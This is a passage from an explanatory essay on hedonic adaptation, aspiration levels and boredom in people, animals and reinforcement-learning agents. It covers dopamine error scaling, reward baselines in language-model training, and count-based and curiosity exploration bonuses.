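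An ordinary prediction error would be ten times larger for the largest amount. The errors become equal if the brain divides each one by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average:

| Juice on offer | Average | Error when juice arrives | Standard deviation | Error ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ml | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.15 ml | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 |
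| 0.5 ml | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

This scaling helps a learner judge how much an error matters. A reward 5 points above the average is informative if rewards usually vary by 2 points, but could easily be chance if they vary by 20. Scaling the errors changes how fast the estimate moves, but the estimate still settles at the true average, where positive and negative errors cancel.

People show a similar effect. Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, asked volunteers in a brain scanner to predict rewards that varied by different amounts. Activity in the midbrain region that contains dopamine cells rose more steeply with the prediction error when rewards varied less, and this adjustment was gradual. In an earlier experiment, Diederen and Schultz (2015), in *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven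 learning in humans*, found that how much people scaled their prediction errors to reward variability was closely related to how accurately they learned the average reward.

The response to a reward also depends on the wider surroundings. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* reports larger dopamine responses to rewards during periods when rewards were scarce.

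### Limited precision

Cells in the retina also adjust so that their firing rates cover the range of light around them. The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker used the eye as an analogy for happiness. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005), they assume that happiness has upper and lower limits, and that people cannot distinguish two options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. They then ask which happiness function would lead to the best choices.

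Suppose a forager can choose between two paths, one yielding an average of 50 pieces of fruit and the other 52, each with a standard deviation of about 5. The forager's happiness ranges from 0 to 1, and it cannot notice differences in happiness smaller than 0.05.

If happiness rises evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 with 100 pieces, the paths give average happiness of 0.50 and 0.52, and the forager can't tell which is better. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 51 pieces, the worse path brings happiness on 42% of trips and the better one on 58%. The forager can easily notice this difference of 0.16.

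Suppose a good season then raises the yields to 80 and 82. With the jump still at 51, both paths bring happiness on almost every trip, so the forager again has no reason to prefer either. Moving the jump to 81 restores the difference of 0.16. The forager is then no longer pleased by 70 pieces of fruit, but it is better at choosing between the paths.

Rayo and Becker prove that a function with a single jump of this kind is the best possible under their assumptions. The jump should be at roughly the level the person can expect if they choose well. Past results and other people's results both provide information about that level, so habituation and comparison with peers follow from the same principle. In one version of the model, people also get used to their peers' success, so a neighbour's lasting good fortune hurts less over time.

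The theory predicts more adaptation than the panel studies find. With the jump at the expected level, the forager is happy on about half of all trips in good and bad seasons alike. The theory also does not easily explain the finding in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) that unequal outcomes lowered people's average momentary happiness even when they did better than their partner.

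The argument requires both an upper bound on happiness and a limit on how small a difference in happiness the forager can perceive. If happiness had no upper bound, evolution could make it rise so steeply that the forager would notice every extra piece of fruit. A program that stores rewards as ordinary decimal numbers can distinguish 0.50 from 0.52, so it has less need to shift its reward scale. But a neural network can have trouble learning small differences between large numbers, which gives it a similar problem.

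### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey and colleagues tested a different possible benefit of fading satisfaction, which is that it makes an agent explore. They gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

The first part is the objective reward, r. The second is surprise, the difference between r and the agent's current estimate of its action's value, Q. The third compares r with ρ (rho), an aspiration level that the designer chooses. For each kind of world, the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most objective reward.

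The first world was a seven-by-seven grid with walls. The agent gained 1 point for every step on the food square and lost 1 point for every step on either of two poison squares. Two other squares were hard to leave. One move in ten went in a random direction. The agent lived for 2,500 steps and could stay on the food square once it found it.

In the second world, the agent landed on a random square after each meal and lived for 12,500 steps. In the third, it could stay on the food, but the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life. The best agents of each type earned these average totals:

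| World | Ordinary reward | Surprise only | Comparison only | Surprise and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent relocated after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps an agent explore. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor of four squares, with food at the other end, and all its value estimates start at zero. An ordinary agent gets no reward from the empty squares, so their values stay at zero and it wanders at random. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives −0.95 on an empty square. That square's value falls below zero, so the next, untried square looks better, and the agent soon reaches the food.

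Dubey and colleagues also used the corridor to explain the results with moving food. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of staying on the food approaches 100 for the ordinary agent, 5 for the comparing agent, and 1.04 for one that also uses surprise. When the food disappears, the ordinary agent takes much longer than the other two to lower its estimate enough to leave.

In a 13-by-13 grid, where food was harder to find, the ordinary and surprise-only agents did very badly. The agent that used only comparison earned 103, and the one that also used surprise earned 130. In a simpler version, where each meal sent the agent back to the start, the comparing agent sometimes hovered near the food without eating, or took three steps to reach it from the next square. Dubey and colleagues suggest it was avoiding a return to the start, because repeated visits had made the values of the squares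 there very negative. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life raised the average total from 132 to 145.

The best aspiration level for the comparing agent varied widely, from 0.9 when the food stayed in place to 0.05 when each meal relocated the agent and 0.001 in the large grid. With a level of −0.1, every empty square would give a reward of 0.1, and the agent would probably never look for food. The designer therefore has to know a good deal about the world beforehand. Comparing agents also had an extra number to tune in the search, which favours them somewhat.

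Dubey and colleagues also tested agents on ten slot machines with different average payouts. Over 5,000 pulls, the ordinary agent earned 4,384, an agent with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,649, and one whose aspirations rose in the early stages earned 4,796. A standard method that adds a bonus for rarely tried machines did better still, with 4,876. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level is thus better than occasional random choices, but it is not the best way to explore when payouts stay the same.

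When the machines were nearly identical, comparison lowered the agent's subjective reward without improving its earnings. When the payouts drifted constantly, the agent earned 30,880 with a fixed aspiration level and 32,220 with ordinary reward. It earned the most, 34,609, when its aspiration level rose by 0.005 on every pull, but its subjective reward kept falling.

Rising aspirations helped because they in effect gave a bonus to machines the agent had neglected, which is useful if their payouts may have improved. If the agent last tried a machine 200 pulls ago, it measured the payout against an aspiration level that was lower by 200 × 0.005 = 1. Its estimate for that machine is therefore about 1 too high compared with its estimate for a machine it has just tried.

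### Aspiration as an optimistic start

A fixed aspiration level has a simpler equivalent. Suppose agent A receives r − ρ and starts all its estimates at 0, while agent B receives plain r and starts them at ρ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.5, B starts at 5. Both agents now take a step that brings no food, with a learning rate of 0.5:

- A: 0 + 0.5 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.25
- B: 5 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5) = 4.75

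B's estimate is still exactly 5 higher than A's and remains so after every later step. An agent that usually picks the highest estimate and sometimes moves at random responds only to differences between estimates. If A and B make the same random moves, they will therefore behave identically.

This is a special case of a result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011). Designers sometimes give each state a score, Φ, and add γΦ(new) − Φ(old) to the reward to guide the agent. Wiewiora shows that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the scores added to its estimates. If every state has the score ρ/(1 − γ), the extra reward is −ρ on each step.

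Wiewiora notes that if an agent's initial value estimates are too low, the time it needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The time grows much more slowly if actions have predictable results and the estimates start high enough.

In a task that never ends, comparison with a fixed aspiration level, without the surprise term, is exactly equivalent to an optimistic starting value of ρ/(1 − γ). In the first world this value is 90, close to the 100 that an agent would get by staying on the food forever. Dubey and colleagues, however, report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting values. That may be true of a particular starting value, or of an agent whose aspirations change.

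The equivalence also means that the comparing agent leaves an empty food square because its estimate for the food is only 5 higher than its estimate for squares it has never tried, not because the food estimate is low in absolute terms. Both agents start untried squares at 0, but the ordinary agent's estimate for the food is 100, while the comparing agent's is 5. Once an agent has tried everything often enough for its estimates to settle, a fixed aspiration level makes no further difference.

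The same analysis explains why the agent in the corridor developed an aversion to food. Dubey and colleagues set the aspiration level at 0.6 and returned the agent to the start after each meal. This is equivalent to starting all estimates at 60, although an agent that eats every three or four steps can expect only about 30. The overestimates are corrected first for the actions the agent uses most, including those that lead to food, so other actions temporarily look better. By step 100 the agent had returned to the best route.

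An experiment with artificial pain in *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) fits this explanation. It used a similar seven-by-seven grid without poison. With food in a fixed place, the agents ranked in the same order as before but were closer together, with 1,859 for ordinary reward, 1,973 for surprise and 2,272 for comparison. In other versions, the agent treated a negative reward as a sign of pain, estimated the probability that it was in pain, and subtracted a multiple of that probability from its reward.

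An agent rewarded only for food never saw such a sign, because food gave a positive reward and everything else gave zero. By the model's formula, its belief in pain soon settled at about 0.05. In a "chronic pain" version, evidence could not change the belief, which stayed at about 0.78. Both agents therefore subtracted a constant, as if they had an aspiration level. They earned 2,280 and 2,266, almost the same as the comparing agent.

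When the food moved, chronic pain raised the agent's average total from 1,587 to 4,142, even though its subjective reward was negative except on the food, where it reached about zero. An agent with ordinary rewards and suitably high starting estimates would have taken the same steps, so the negative rewards were not essential.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to neural networks. Lowering every reward by a constant makes a network explore more, while raising every reward makes it favour actions it has already seen. Raising rewards is useful when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot test its guesses.

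The equivalence fails if the agent can end the task. Suppose an agent that does not discount future rewards can finish in two steps with a reward of 1 or in ten steps with a reward of 2. It prefers the longer route. If the designer subtracts an aspiration level of 0.2 on every step, the short route is worth 0.6 and the long one 0, so the agent now prefers the short route. The subtraction changes the agent's goal because it penalizes taking more time.

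### Surprise as a shorter horizon

Subtracting the agent's own estimate has a different effect. With a weight of 1 on the objective reward and w on surprise, the reward is (1 + w)r − wQ. Putting this into the update rule gives:

Q ← Q + α × [(1 + w)r − wQ + γQ(next) − Q]

Collecting the terms gives:

Q ← Q + α(1 + w) × [r + γ/(1 + w) × Q(next) − Q]

This is ordinary learning with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w) and a learning rate of α(1 + w), so the agent changes its estimates faster and gives less weight to distant rewards. It discounts them more because the surprise term compares the reward at a single moment with an estimate of all future reward, which penalises the agent for expecting rewards far ahead.

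In the T-shaped maze, adding surprise with a weight of 0.8 would lower γ from 0.9 to 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, so the agent would turn towards the nearby crumb instead of the larger piece of cheese.

In the world with moving food, the best surprise-only agent had a weight of 0.9, so its discount factor of 0.99 was effectively 0.52. Dubey and colleagues tuned the ordinary agent's learning rate but kept its discount factor at 0.99, and they acknowledge they did not study discounting in detail. An ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.52 and a correspondingly higher learning rate would behave the same way. The simulations therefore show that a shorter horizon and faster learning can help when the world changes, but not that surprise adds any further benefit.

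Surprise also limits the damage from high aspirations by shortening the horizon. With γ at 0.99 and without surprise, an aspiration level of 0.6 can push the value of an empty square down to −0.6/(1 − 0.99) = −60. If surprise and comparison both have a weight of 1, the lowest value is −0.6/(2 − 0.99), or about −0.6.

### The baselines that programs already subtract

Machine learning already uses a form of adaptation, but in the learning algorithm rather than the reward function. In *reward centring*, an agent in a continuing task subtracts its average reward so far from each new reward. If it earns 1 every four steps, its average is 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.999, its estimates of future reward all include about 0.25/(1 − 0.999) = 250, while the choice between two moves may depend on a difference of less than 1. Centring removes the 250 and leaves the difference, much as Rayo and Becker's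 forager shifts its scale to the range of its available options.

Developers do something similar when they train language models with *group-relative advantages*. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing:

| Scores of four answers | Average | Scores after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
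| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| 10, 11, 11, 10 | 10.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |

Without the subtraction, the larger scores would make learning erratic. Suppose a model gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and they score 10 and 11. Each update makes the answer just given more probable, in proportion to its score. The model therefore takes a large step towards A about half the time and a slightly larger one towards B the rest of the time, and its net progress towards B comes only from the small difference between them. Subtracting 10.5 from both scores makes every update favour B, because the algorithm then makes A less probable when the model gives A and B more probable when it gives B.

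Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the average direction of learning, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1 and the constant's effects cancel out. A baseline of this kind steadies learning without changing which answers training should favor. Unlike a fixed aspiration level, it doesn't encourage extra exploration. If all four answers get the same score, whether 0 or 10, the adjusted scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from them.

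Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, much as dopamine cells adjust to the range of juice on offer. This step is less neutral because it can change how much each question counts, even though it keeps the order of the answers to each. Scores of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1, but so do scores of 0 and 0.01, so a trivial difference between answers to one question affects the model as much as a large difference on another.

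## Boredom in people and other animals

*Boredom* is an unpleasant state that pushes an agent to leave an activity that has stopped engaging or teaching it. Hedonic adaptation doesn't necessarily have this effect. Someone who no longer notices how comfortable their armchair is may still sit in it happily all evening. A bored person wants to occupy their mind but rejects everything available, and often can't say what would satisfy them. Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) call this a "desire bind" in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*.

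Boredom differs from apathy and satiety because it includes a desire to do something. An apathetic person has little interest in anything, and an animal that has eaten enough may be content to lie down and do nothing. Fatigue makes a person want to rest, but a long rest can itself be boring. Having little to do is not enough to cause boredom, since people who are relaxing don't mind it.

Bodily measurements do little to help identify boredom. About half the studies of heart rate and sweating find that bored people are highly aroused, and the rest find the opposite. Researchers therefore mostly ask people how bored they are, which they can't do with animals such as mink and mice.

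### Boredom and learning

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people get bored when an activity stops teaching them anything. Twenty-five students spent about an hour guessing numbers between 0 and 100, and earned more points the closer they came. They played 24 games of 30 guesses each and rated their boredom on every fourth guess. In some games the numbers clustered around a hidden average, which players could gradually learn. In others the numbers were completely random, and in the rest the computer showed players each number before they guessed.

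Geana (2015), in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, an earlier thesis on the same experiments, gives the average ratings:

| Game | What a player could learn | Average boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Number shown in advance | Nothing | 80.4 |
| Random numbers | Only that they were random | 63.1 |
| Numbers around a hidden average | The average | 41.3 |

Players earned the most points in the games they found most boring, so a lack of reward can't explain the boredom. Ratings for the random games began close to those for the learnable games and ended close to those for the games with the answers shown, perhaps because players needed several guesses to discover that there was no pattern. However, the average rating for the random games did not differ significantly from the other two, so the experiment is better evidence that people dislike having nothing left to learn than that they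 dislike noise.

Across all the games, players were less bored when their errors were shrinking faster. The strength of this relationship is unclear, because the paper reports that it accounted for 26% of the variation in boredom, while the thesis reports 58% for what appears to be the same analysis. Both grouped similar games together before calculating the figure, which usually makes a relationship look stronger.

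The result bears on an old puzzle about brains that learn by reducing prediction errors. If that were an animal's only aim, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would be surprising. The games with the answers shown are predictable in a similar way, though less extreme. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) suggests that boredom depends partly on how fast these errors are falling. Both a dark room and endless random noise would then be boring, because the room leaves no errors to reduce and the errors from the noise never fall.

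In a second experiment, 20 students could press a button to quit a game and start another, which was equally likely to be any of the three kinds. Each game could last up to 100 guesses, and the session lasted about 50 minutes whatever they did. To earn the most money, they should have stayed in every game that showed the answers and left the others quickly. Instead they stayed longest in the learnable games, and nobody played any game to the end.

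Geana estimates that leaving the easy games early cost people just one or two dollars, so the experiment shows only that they would pay a small amount to escape boredom. In a pilot study, people offered as much as $40 for a monotonous task still quit much earlier than they should have if they cared only about money. Some of the published statistics don't match the stated number of participants in these experiments, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

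### The cost of staying

A dull task may be bearable until a person remembers something better to do. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that feelings such as boredom and mental effort signal *opportunity cost*, the value of what a person gives up by continuing their current activity.

Geana and colleagues tested this by changing what people expected to do next. Forty students played the same 20-minute game, choosing between two slot machines, and knew from the start what they would do afterward. Ten would watch an entertaining video, ten would count the words in an article on mathematical typography, and the rest would play one of two other games. Those who expected the video rated the slot machines as more boring than did those who expected to count words.

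The students could not start the video early, so thinking about it gave them no practical reason to change how they played. Danckert and Elpidorou describe a similar effect in people left alone with their thoughts. People in a room with a half-finished Lego puzzle and other things they weren't allowed to touch were more bored than people in an empty room. Boredom seems to depend on the alternatives a person has in mind, even when the person can't pursue them.

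The slot-machine game also measured exploration. In each round, the students saw three payouts from one machine and one from the other, then chose either once or six times. In the longer rounds, students who were more bored chose the less familiar machine more often. They also made more random choices, which could mean they were careless, but carelessness would not explain the extra preference for the unfamiliar machine. In rounds with a single choice, where students had no later chance to use what they learned, the relationship between boredom and exploration was not significant. This pattern fits the idea that boredom promotes useful exploration, but it is only a correlation, and people who like trying new things might get bored more easily.

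Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turn the idea into a formula and use it to separate boredom from mental fatigue. On their account, fatigue reflects the value of pausing to work through what one already knows, for example by replaying past events in memory. Boredom reflects the value of going out to learn something new. The total value of an action is:

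total value = expected reward + value of information

The value of information is the improvement it would bring to each future choice, multiplied by the expected number of such choices, with more distant ones discounted.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and its payout rises or falls by 1 with equal probability every round, whether or not anyone plays it. Its average payout stays at 0, so the agent earns 1 less on average by trying it than by playing the first. But the longer the agent ignores it, the further its payout may have drifted.

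After two rounds, there is a 25% chance that the drifting machine pays 2, which is 1 more than the steady machine pays. If it pays less, the agent can go back to the steady machine. Trying the drifting machine therefore improves each later choice by 0.25 on average. With three choices left after the test, the total benefit is 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1. After four rounds, there is a 25% chance that the machine pays 2 and a 6.25% chance that it pays 4, so the average improvement is 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 3, or about 0.44. Over three later choices, the benefit is now about 1.31, which is more than the cost, so the agent should try the machine.

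This would explain why boredom grows during a task that hasn't changed. The steady machine is as good as ever, but the agent knows less and less about the alternative. It also explains why people explore more when they have more choices left. With five later choices instead of three, the test would already have been worthwhile after two rounds.

Opportunity cost alone does not fully explain boredom. Danckert and Elpidorou point out that effort and fatigue may also signal opportunity cost, although they feel different from boredom. Agrawal and colleagues can account for this by tying fatigue and boredom to different alternatives. Opportunity-cost accounts have more difficulty explaining why people remain bored by tasks they have good reason to finish. A tax return is still boring the night before it is due, when finishing it matters far more than anything else one could do.

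### When to leave a food patch

Animals face a simple version of the same decision whenever they feed. Suppose a bird finds a bush that yields 8 berries in the first minute, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and the next bush is two minutes away. The bird has to decide when to leave.

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published a rule for this, the *marginal value theorem*. The bird should leave when the next minute in the bush would yield less than its average over the whole trip, including travel. If it leaves after two minutes, it gets 12 berries in four minutes, or 3 a minute. A third minute would yield only 2, so it should go. The third column of the table confirms that two minutes is best:

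| Minutes in the bush | Berries | Berries per minute | With 6 for each new bush | With 3 for the third minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.67 | **4.67** | 2.67 |
| 2 | 12 | **3** | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 2.8 | 4 | **3.4** |
| 4 | 15 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The rule assumes that the bird already knows what bushes in the area are like. If it has just arrived, it also learns about the area from each new bush, which helps it find more food later. If that knowledge is worth 6 berries per bush, the bird should leave after one minute, as the fourth column shows. As it gets to know the area, it will learn less from each new bush. Once the knowledge is worth less than 4 berries per bush, the bird should again stay for two minutes.

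Information can also be a reason to stay. If the bird would learn something worth 3 berries in the third minute, such as whether this kind of bush has more fruit near the ground, it should stay for three minutes, as in the last column. A forager that values information may leave earlier or later than one that considers only food, depending on where it can learn more.

*Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that learns less from each further observation of the same patch. After six observations, another look is worth a fifth as much as an equally surprising first look at a new patch.

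They tested it with a computer game in which 25 people played an archer. Enemies came in seven waves of up to 35, and the player earned a point for each enemy they hit. The enemies in a wave appeared at about the same height on the screen, and the average heights of the waves clustered around the place where a final enemy would appear. That enemy was worth 30 points, and the player had one shot at it. Players had 150 arrows for the seven waves and could run from a wave at any time.

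As the model predicted, people left the early waves sooner, even though their aim was improving, and stayed longer in the later ones. Their first shots in each new wave also became more accurate, so they were learning about the waves in general. But a player who saved arrows at first, in case they ran out, would also have stayed longer in later waves. The experiment also did not measure boredom, so it shows that people leave early when there is more to learn elsewhere, but not that boredom makes them leave.

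One possible mechanism involves norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that affects alertness. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kane and colleagues, in which raising rodents' baseline level of norepinephrine made them explore more in a task where they decided when to leave a food patch.

### A preferred level of engagement

Danckert and Elpidorou think boredom concerns more than information. They argue that people have a preferred range of mental engagement, and that boredom is one sign that they have left it. To detect this, the brain would need a desired level of engagement, an estimate of the present level and a way to compare the two. Trudel and colleagues liken the process to how the body regulates its temperature, except that experience can shift the preferred range and people can act to avoid boredom they expect.

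On this view, a person can get bored because a task is too easy or because it is too hard to follow. Trudel and colleagues cite an experiment by Struk and colleagues in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won or lost every round. Those who felt they had very high or very low control were the most bored. In another study, Westgate and Wilson varied the difficulty of a task resembling air traffic control and found the most boredom at the easiest and hardest levels.

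An account based on information can also explain these results, because people learn little from a task they have mastered or one they can't follow. It explains the effects of meaning less well. Agrawal and colleagues mention that people find the same task less boring if doing it well raises money for charity, although they learn no more from it. In their formula, the donation would count as extra reward. Danckert and Elpidorou note that regular family meals can be absorbing even though they aren't new, and that a conversation in an unknown language may be very boring despite its novelty.

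The account is weak because it can fit almost any result. A researcher can explain someone's boredom with an easy task by assuming a higher preferred level, or their enjoyment of it by assuming a lower one. To make a prediction, the researcher has to know the preferred level beforehand. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest changing how much engagement people expect from a task and then varying how repetitive it is. If the account is right, the same task should bore people more when they expected more engagement.

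### Animals in bare cages

Many farm and laboratory animals live in small cages with nothing to do. People often describe them as bored, apathetic or depressed, especially if they hardly move. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) found a way to tell these states apart. A bored animal should take more interest in anything new, and an apathetic one should take less. An animal that has lost the ability to feel pleasure, a common symptom of depression, should lose interest only in things it would normally enjoy.

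Researchers presented ten things to 29 mink, 16 in bare cages and 13 in larger, more complex ones. Some were unpleasant, such as puffs of air, some were attractive, such as objects to chase, and others were neutral, such as candles. The mink in bare cages approached all three kinds sooner and spent more time with them. This is what we would expect if they were bored, and it counts against both apathy and a loss of pleasure, but it doesn't show how the animals felt. The opportunity-cost account would also predict this result, because the other mink had more to do in their cages and so gave up more by stopping to look at a candle.

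Other evidence is less specific to boredom. *Bored at home?*, a review of research on laboratory rats and mice, reports that mice gnaw their bars and run in circles less in more stimulating cages, but stress could also cause such behaviour. A more direct test might rely on how time seems to pass slowly for bored people. Researchers could train an animal to expect food after a fixed delay, then see whether it starts to look for the food too early after a monotonous day. The method has worked in starlings, but the review found no such study in rodents. *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* reports that there is still little evidence on whether or how animals experience anything like boredom.

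### Paying for useless information

There is better evidence that animals want information. At Columbia University, the neuroscientist Jennifer Bussell gave mice a choice between two ports, each with an odour. Only at one port could the mouse tell from the odour whether water was coming. The choice did not affect whether the mouse got water. In early results that Bussell presented in *The Desire to Know*, 14 mice chose the informative port 67% of the time. When they had no choice of port, they reached the informative one faster than the other, in 0.54 seconds rather than 0.80. When the researchers swapped the ports, the mice's preference followed the information.

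The mice still chose the informative port when it gave much less water than the other port. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would not. Suppose both ports give water on half the trials, and the water is worth 1. The odour at the informative port has a value of 1 on half the trials and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.5, while the odour at the other port always has a value of 0.5. The learner therefore values the two ports equally, and if the informative port gave less water, the learner would choose the other one.

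*Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) similarly found that monkeys reliably gave up water to learn in advance what they would receive.

These animals may not want knowledge for its own sake. If good news pleases a mouse more than bad news disappoints it, the mouse will find the informative port more pleasant on average. But Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn't you like to know?* that the mouse brain has distinct representations of the desire for knowledge and the desire for a water reward, which suggests that mice don't value information simply as they value water.

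Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in *To know or not to know?* that an animal can remember information that has no immediate use and draw on it later. A habit of seeking information could therefore benefit an animal over its lifetime, even if it leads the animal to give up some water in a laboratory.

In Agrawal and colleagues' formula, information has value only because it leads to more reward later. The mice gave something up to get information that could not help them in the task, which adds to the case that curiosity is part of an animal's reward function. Machine-learning researchers have often built curiosity into the reward function too, by giving agents an extra reward for novelty or learning.

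### When boredom doesn't help

The mink in bare cages approached both pleasant and unpleasant things sooner, and bored people sometimes seek out unpleasant experiences too. Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study in which researchers left people in an empty room with nothing to do except think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. Many pressed it, although they had felt the shock beforehand and had said they would pay not to feel it again. In later studies, people shocked themselves more often when researchers made them bored than when they made them sad.

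Choosing the shock is hard to explain as useful exploration, because people who already know what it feels like have little to learn from it. It also isn't clear why a high opportunity cost should make anyone choose pain. One possible explanation is that a drive that is useful on average can still lead to harmful behavior in unusual surroundings. A restless animal can usually leave an uneventful place, but people in the experiment had nowhere to go and only a button to press. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, we can't assume that what a bored person does next is good for them.

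Some people are bored much more often than others. They often know they want to do something but fail to start anything worthwhile, which Danckert and Elpidorou call a "failure to launch". This is hard to explain if boredom is mainly a guide to better activities, because people who are often bored should then be good at finding them. According to Trudel and colleagues, people who are easily bored also have higher rates of depression, anxiety, problem gambling and drug use. These are correlations, and depression could just as easily cause boredom as result from it.

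Trudel and colleagues suggest that such people may expect too much engagement from ordinary activities. Few things satisfy them, so they look for stronger stimulation. When this also disappoints them, they come to expect even less from whatever is available. They may also misjudge how engaged they are, or how rewarding an activity will be.

Difficulty paying attention could have a similar effect. In an experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people did a long task that required steady concentration. At first, their boredom was unrelated to their mistakes. Later, people who had made more mistakes became more bored, and people who were more bored went on to make more mistakes. Someone who can't concentrate will learn little from even an informative activity, and may have the same trouble with the next one. Boredom could then lead them to keep switching activities without finding a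 more engaging one.

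## Curiosity and boredom as rewards for artificial agents

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build something like curiosity and boredom into artificial agents. They usually do this with an *intrinsic reward*, which is reward computed from an agent's own learning or experience and not from success at a task. The agent then learns from a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

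The designer sets β, the weight on curiosity, and must also decide what the intrinsic reward should measure, which is harder. The main candidates are the rarity of a state, the size of the agent's prediction errors, and the speed at which those errors shrink.

### Why random moves are not enough

Suppose an agent has four possible moves and can reach a reward only by making ten particular moves in a row. If it moves at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰), or about once in a trillion if the reward is twenty moves away. Until the first success, temporal-difference learning can't help, because all rewards and estimates are zero, and so are the prediction errors.

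Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs and jumps through rooms full of traps, became the standard test for this problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent making random moves finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards.

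High starting estimates, which have the same effect as a fixed aspiration level, are not enough either. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues tested them in five hard-to-explore Atari games in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), and they helped in only one. This is probably because when a neural network's estimate for one screen falls, its estimates for similar-looking screens fall too, including those the agent hasn't seen.

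### Bonuses for rarely visited states

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

bonus = β/√N

With β at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

In the T-shaped maze, suppose the agent once tried the right arm but turned back before it reached the cheese. That arm has a value of 0 and a bonus of 1. The left arm, with its crumb, has a value of 0.9 and a bonus that shrinks with each visit. After 100 visits, the left arm's total is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the same as the right arm's. After one more visit, the left arm's total is lower, so the agent tries the right arm again.

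In a small environment, this kind of bonus provably limits how much reward the agent loses before it behaves almost perfectly. A bonus of β/N fades too quickly to give the same guarantee.

Counting fails in a video game because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given all the screens so far. Call this probability ρ before the agent sees a screen, and ρ′ after the model has learned from it once. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N/n, where n is the total number of screens, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations gives:

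N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, its pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.9703/0.0097, or about 2. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

The researchers tested the pseudo-count in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then rose in step with the true count but remained only a fraction of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with the bonus learned to reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

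That was a record in 2016, but scores from this period don't reliably show which bonus is best. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same, stronger learning algorithm. All of them did better in Montezuma's Revenge than in their original papers, and the older pseudo-counts matched the newer methods at about 5,000 points. Much of the apparent progress had come from better learning algorithms. The comparison was a little unfair to random network distillation, one of the newer methods, because it left out other techniques that had contributed to that method's original results.

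### Bonuses for prediction errors

An agent can also get a bonus for being surprised. It predicts what will happen after each action, and the size of its error is the bonus. As it learns about a place, its errors there shrink, so it has more to gain elsewhere.

The difficulty is deciding what to predict. An agent that tries to predict every dot on the screen will make large errors when it watches leaves in the wind, although the leaves don't matter to it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this in three steps:

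1. One network looks at two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do so, it summarises each screen as a list of numbers, called features.
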